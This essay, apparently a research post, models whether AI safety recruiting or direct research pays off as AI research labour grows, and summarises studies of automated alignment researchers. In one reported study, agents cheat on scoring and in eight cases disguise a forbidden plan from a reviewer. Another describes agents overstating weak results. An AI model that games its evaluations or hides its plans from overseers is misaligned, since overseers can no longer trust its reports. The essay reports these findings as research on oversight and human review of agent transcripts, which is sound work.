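Output = H^a × A^(1 − a)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on people. One more person adds a × (A/H)^(1 − a). At a = 0.3, a hundredfold rise in AI labour multiplies that amount by 100^0.7, or about 25.

If value is the logarithm of output, one more person adds a/H to it, whatever A is, so the person is not 25 times as valuable. This is because the research one more person adds grows in proportion to the total. At a = 0.3, the added value is 30% of what the same person would add to a field with no AI labour, where output is H.

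AI labour could also replace people in some tasks but not others. Suppose a project takes one research-year and AI can do up to 70% of it. With little AI labour, output is H + A, as if AI could replace people completely. But 1,000 people who spend all their time on the remaining 30% can finish at most 3,333 projects a year. Once there is enough AI labour to reach that limit, only more people can raise output, and each one adds 3.3 projects a year.

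| How AI labour works, with 1,000 people in the field | Research-years one more person adds, A = 1,000 | Research-years one more person adds, A = 100,000 | Share of total output, A = 1,000 | Share of total output, A = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces people | 1 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Complements people, a = 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Replaces people in 70% of each project | 1 | 3.3 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

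In the last row, one more person's share of output falls at first and then recovers. So even if AI is replacing researchers in today's tasks, people could still be the scarcest input in the future. The recovery depends on AI remaining unable to do the last 30%.

*The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* estimates that the number of AI researchers people could run grows 25-fold a year, while human research capacity grows by about 5% a year. At that rate, AI labour would grow a hundredfold in about 17 months. However, the estimate covers AI research labour in general, and companies may use little of it for alignment.

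### What the cases mean for recruiting and research

Suppose the deadline is ten years away and a recruit trains for two years, then works for eight. The field stays at 1,000 people, and they do all the research until AI labour equal to 100,000 people arrives at once. The next table compares the recruit's work with one year of research done now, valuing each year's research as the logarithm of that year's output. It leaves out anyone the recruit brings into the field.

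| AI labour arrives | Replaces people | Complements people, a = 0.3 | Replaces people in 70% of each project |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | 0.08 | 2.4 | 8 |
| After four years | 2.1 | 3.8 | 8 |

If AI replaces human researchers, its arrival works almost like a deadline, so the switch from field-building to research should come sooner. Someone who expects this within two years should do research now, or train people who will be ready in a few months. If AI complements human researchers, a new recruit is still worth more than a year of direct research, even if their training ends just as AI labour arrives. The figures apply only to a recruit who would not have joined the field anyway.

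The results change if value depends on all the research the field has accumulated by the deadline. Early and late work then add equally to the total, so if AI replaces people after four years, the recruit is worth eight times as much as the research-year. But the field will have done 610,000 research-years by the deadline, and the recruit's eight are about 0.001% of them, so neither choice makes much difference. Work that makes AI labour more useful or safer to use would matter far more.

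If AI complements people, the recruit adds about 47 research-years by the deadline, most of them after AI labour arrives. Direct research now can also become more valuable, because it builds skills the researcher will use later. Suppose a year of research makes her 5% more effective during the six years when each person adds 7.5 research-years a year. That improvement adds about 2.3 research-years, more than twice as much as the research itself.

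*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* draws the same distinction without formulas. In its additive model, AI will do most of the work and research done now contributes little. In its multiplicative model, people increasingly manage AI systems as a professor manages graduate students, and experience gained today might be worth ten times as much later. A reader asked whether present safety research is therefore mainly a way to train researchers. The post's author thought both the training and the findings were significant.

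### Automated researchers with clear targets

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most direct test of automated alignment research so far, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the study used Anthropic's models as researchers.

Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of failure that existing tests can measure:

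- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions as training data.

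The best methods beat the untrained model on all ten failures in a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. By then, five agents would have cost about $130 in model use, excluding the compute for training, while a researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

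The comparison gave the agents several advantages. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, perhaps partly because the researchers had no chance to fix problems. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

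In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. This suggests that agents can already replace people who propose methods for a well-defined problem. But people had defined the problem, chosen the tests and written the literature that every run began with.

The agents also improved a slightly more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

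### Automated researchers with open questions

Agents did much worse when they had to judge for themselves what counted as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each paper, and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a conference.

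The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions that closely resembled those the original authors had taken. But they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the money for model use unspent. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

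The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. In this case, the missing ability was deciding what to do about a known problem.

Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, as Chen and colleagues did, so a difference in models cannot explain the contrast. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents could see from a score at every step whether they were improving. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had to decide whether a question was worth pursuing and whether the evidence answered it.

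The evidence against the agents is still limited. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

Arcadia Impact's alignment team also had limited success with a system it built to speed up its own research. The team's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that the system did not make researchers more productive, though it was useful for collecting examples of how automated research goes wrong.

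### Anthropic's measure of its own work

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from 0, where AI does nothing, to 5, where no human takes part. "Leads" is level 4, meaning AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work is at level 5.

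Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company made the estimate itself from internal records such as Slack messages. The estimate covers AI development in general, and only about 6% of the computing for that work went to safety in a sample week in July. It also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% is a share of working time and supervision takes no time, people can do about 1.35 times as much work when AI leads those tasks. Time spent on supervision would reduce that gain.

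Staff estimates are higher. gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and that the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview. Such answers are hard to interpret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

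The remaining human work seems to be becoming a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review now limits progress. Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slower stages of a process limit how much is gained by speeding up one stage. This resembles the 70% case, where people become the limit after AI has taken over most of the work.

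The line between the two kinds of work is also moving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's success on a test of reproducing published results from their code and data rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. AI may also become good at research judgement. According to gentic.news's account of the company's figures, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good problem, but the trend gives little reason to assume that people will remain better at choosing problems.

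### Will newcomers fall behind?

In the comments under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, people disagreed about how much newcomers can still contribute. The commenter who expected AI to overtake human experts in 2028, and would therefore put less effort into early-stage recruiting, thought that perhaps half of the people entering AI safety in the next year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability".

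If AI replaces people in every task, the commenter's advice is sound, but only partly because recruits would fall behind the AI systems. Even a recruit who matched them would be one of 101,000 equally good researchers in the earlier example, so only someone far better than the AI systems would add much.

If AI complements people, a recruit can be worse than AI at most research tasks and still contribute by doing the others. Suppose the 50% figure is right, recruits who fall behind contribute nothing after two years of training, and the rest contribute fully. The average recruit's value then halves, from 2.4 research-years to 1.2 in the earlier table, or from 8 to 4 if 30% of each project needs a human. Recruiting could still be worthwhile, but it would justify less time and money per recruit.

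The commenter also addressed this, expecting that people without enough knowledge of AI safety would soon manage AI agents no better than another AI agent could. So the disagreement is about whether AI will replace people in supervision as well as in research. Recruits who supervise badly could also do harm. A reader of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* described language models as multiplying a person's competence, which is negative for some people.

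One reply to the 50% claim was that the people field-building attracts are among the smartest and will already have used AI to learn faster, so they won't need five years of research before they can help.

Faster training matters most if AI is about to replace people. In the earlier example, where AI labour arrives after two years, cutting training from two years to six months raises a recruit's value from 0.08 to 1.6 research-years if AI replaces people. If AI complements people, the value rises from 2.4 to 3.9.

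Nobody in the exchange gave data on how much AI speeds up newcomers, but there is a reason to expect experienced researchers to gain more. The reader who described AI as a multiplier found it useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because wrong answers were often convincing and usually came first. Newcomers who cannot spot wrong answers may use AI to learn faster but also pick up mistakes faster.

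The other reply came from the commenter who thought recruits do most of their good outside research. If so, a forecast of research ability is a poor guide to a recruit's value. The first commenter accepted that the argument applied much less to policy and communication, but thought newcomers who could not help with research would struggle to find mentors. That problem is more serious for MATS than for a programme that trains policy staff.

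### Work that may stay scarce

Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which questions matter. AI can suggest ways to make a concern precise, but people still have to judge whether a suggestion captures what worried them. Africa thought this unlikely to change within 18 months of March 2026. He concluded that senior researchers with good judgement would become much more valuable, and that funders should stop paying for more people to carry out experiments.

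Kirgis and colleagues' results support the first part of this view. Still, agents proposed sensible directions in both studies that used Claude Opus 4.8. They could not reliably tell when an approach had failed or whether a result was good enough. For now, the ability to judge results may therefore be scarcer than ideas.

Even an AI researcher that can judge its own work might report it misleadingly, so deciding what to trust is a separate task. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. Somebody also has to decide how far to trust the reviewer, since it was the same model as the agents.

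People do very little of this checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of them to humans. For people to check a larger share, Anthropic will need more reviewers or better ways to choose which transcripts they read.

Better methods of checking AI models could matter more than better human supervisors. Someone who replied to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* argued that human expertise in a particular problem would be a bottleneck only for a short time, and that the lasting constraint would be whether developers could safely use their most powerful models at all. Methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning would ease that constraint for every problem. The post's author objected that nobody can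 measure the chance of a catastrophe scientifically, so nobody can show that a new method makes a stronger model as safe as a weaker one. The person who replied suggested asking instead whether the safety team is equally worried about both models.

People who work on policy and communication may also stay scarce, because officials and company leaders making decisions about AI may want to hear from people they know and can hold responsible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists work that people can do before AI research takes off, such as creating institutions that prevent extreme concentrations of power and building AI tools for collective decisions.

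Such work can also change how much AI labour goes to alignment. Suppose all of that labour comes from one company, and someone persuades it to raise safety's share of its research computing from 6% to 7%. AI labour for alignment then rises by a sixth. With 1,000 human researchers, a = 0.3 and logarithmic returns, this is worth as much as adding about 430 researchers. Few people could bring about such a change, but even a 1% chance of doing so would be worth about four researchers. Anthropic itself warns that computing is an imperfect measure of attention to safety.

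### Training people to direct AI researchers

Existing programmes mostly teach people to do research themselves. Someone directing AI agents that do research has to choose a question, set the standard of evidence in advance, notice when the agents have drifted from the task, and stop work that isn't leading anywhere. People who have never run an experiment will find this difficult, so training them to direct agents would still include some hands-on research.

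Trainees could practise on material from the recent studies. Kirgis and colleagues have released the original authors' reviews, along with the agents' logs and paper for the one study that is already public. A trainee could grade the agents' paper and compare that grade with the original authors' reviews. Trainees might also try to tell cheating attempts, like those Chen and colleagues found, from honest ones.

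Programmes could also test whether their graduates add anything. One group of agents would work alone on the research question from an unpublished paper, and another would work on it under a trainee's direction with the same budget. The researchers who wrote the paper would then grade both results without knowing which was which. If the trainee's agents did no better, the trainee would not yet be a useful complement to them. No programme seems to have published such a comparison.

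The harder problem is how trainees gain judgement. Junior researchers often learn it while doing experiments for someone more senior, who benefits from their work. In the earlier example of a part-time mentor, two trainees worked a total of 20 hours a week on her project in return for five hours of supervision. If agents can do the same work at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for model use, the trainees save her only about $80 a week, and mentoring them takes five hours that she could have spent directing agents.

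This means mentoring takes more away from supervisors' own research just as experienced supervisors become more valuable. If AI complements people, the field should still train successors, but funders may have to pay mentors for supervision that used to benefit the mentors' own projects. If AI will soon replace supervisors too, the five hours are better spent on research.

### Early research that sets the tests

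Research done now may keep its value even if AI later replaces human researchers, because automated researchers will use its questions and tests. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one test, the improvements did not carry over to other tests, so the agents needed several good tests for each failure. When they removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, although each figure comes from a single run.

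Suppose a new test makes all later automated research 1% more productive. If AI replaces people and does nearly all the research, total output also rises by about 1%. Under logarithmic returns, that is worth as much each year as adding ten researchers to a field of 1,000 with no AI labour. If AI complements people and a = 0.3, output rises by only 0.7%, which is worth about as much as adding seven. Direct research like this could be worth more than a recruit who will be ready only after AI labour arrives.

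However, Chen and colleagues point out that tests need revising as models become more capable, and that some failures that could become dangerous in later models have no test yet. They suggest developing automated ways to turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. If that works, part of the advantage of building tests early will disappear. A test also adds value only until somebody else would have made one as good.

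Early research can lead automated researchers in the wrong direction too. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which came from an influential earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues made the agents look for more original methods, the result did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy in open-ended audits. If the human literature has concentrated on an easy version of a problem, thousands of agents may do the same.

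Someone choosing a project can allow for this by asking how much AI will speed it up. The person who replied about safe use suggested three kinds of work to do before AI takes over most research: methods for overseeing AI researchers, problems such as policy that AI will not speed up much, and problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can handle. The list does not include ordinary experiments that agents will soon do for a few dollars an hour. A new researcher who would otherwise spend the next two years on such experiments gives up less by trying field-building than they would have a few years ago.
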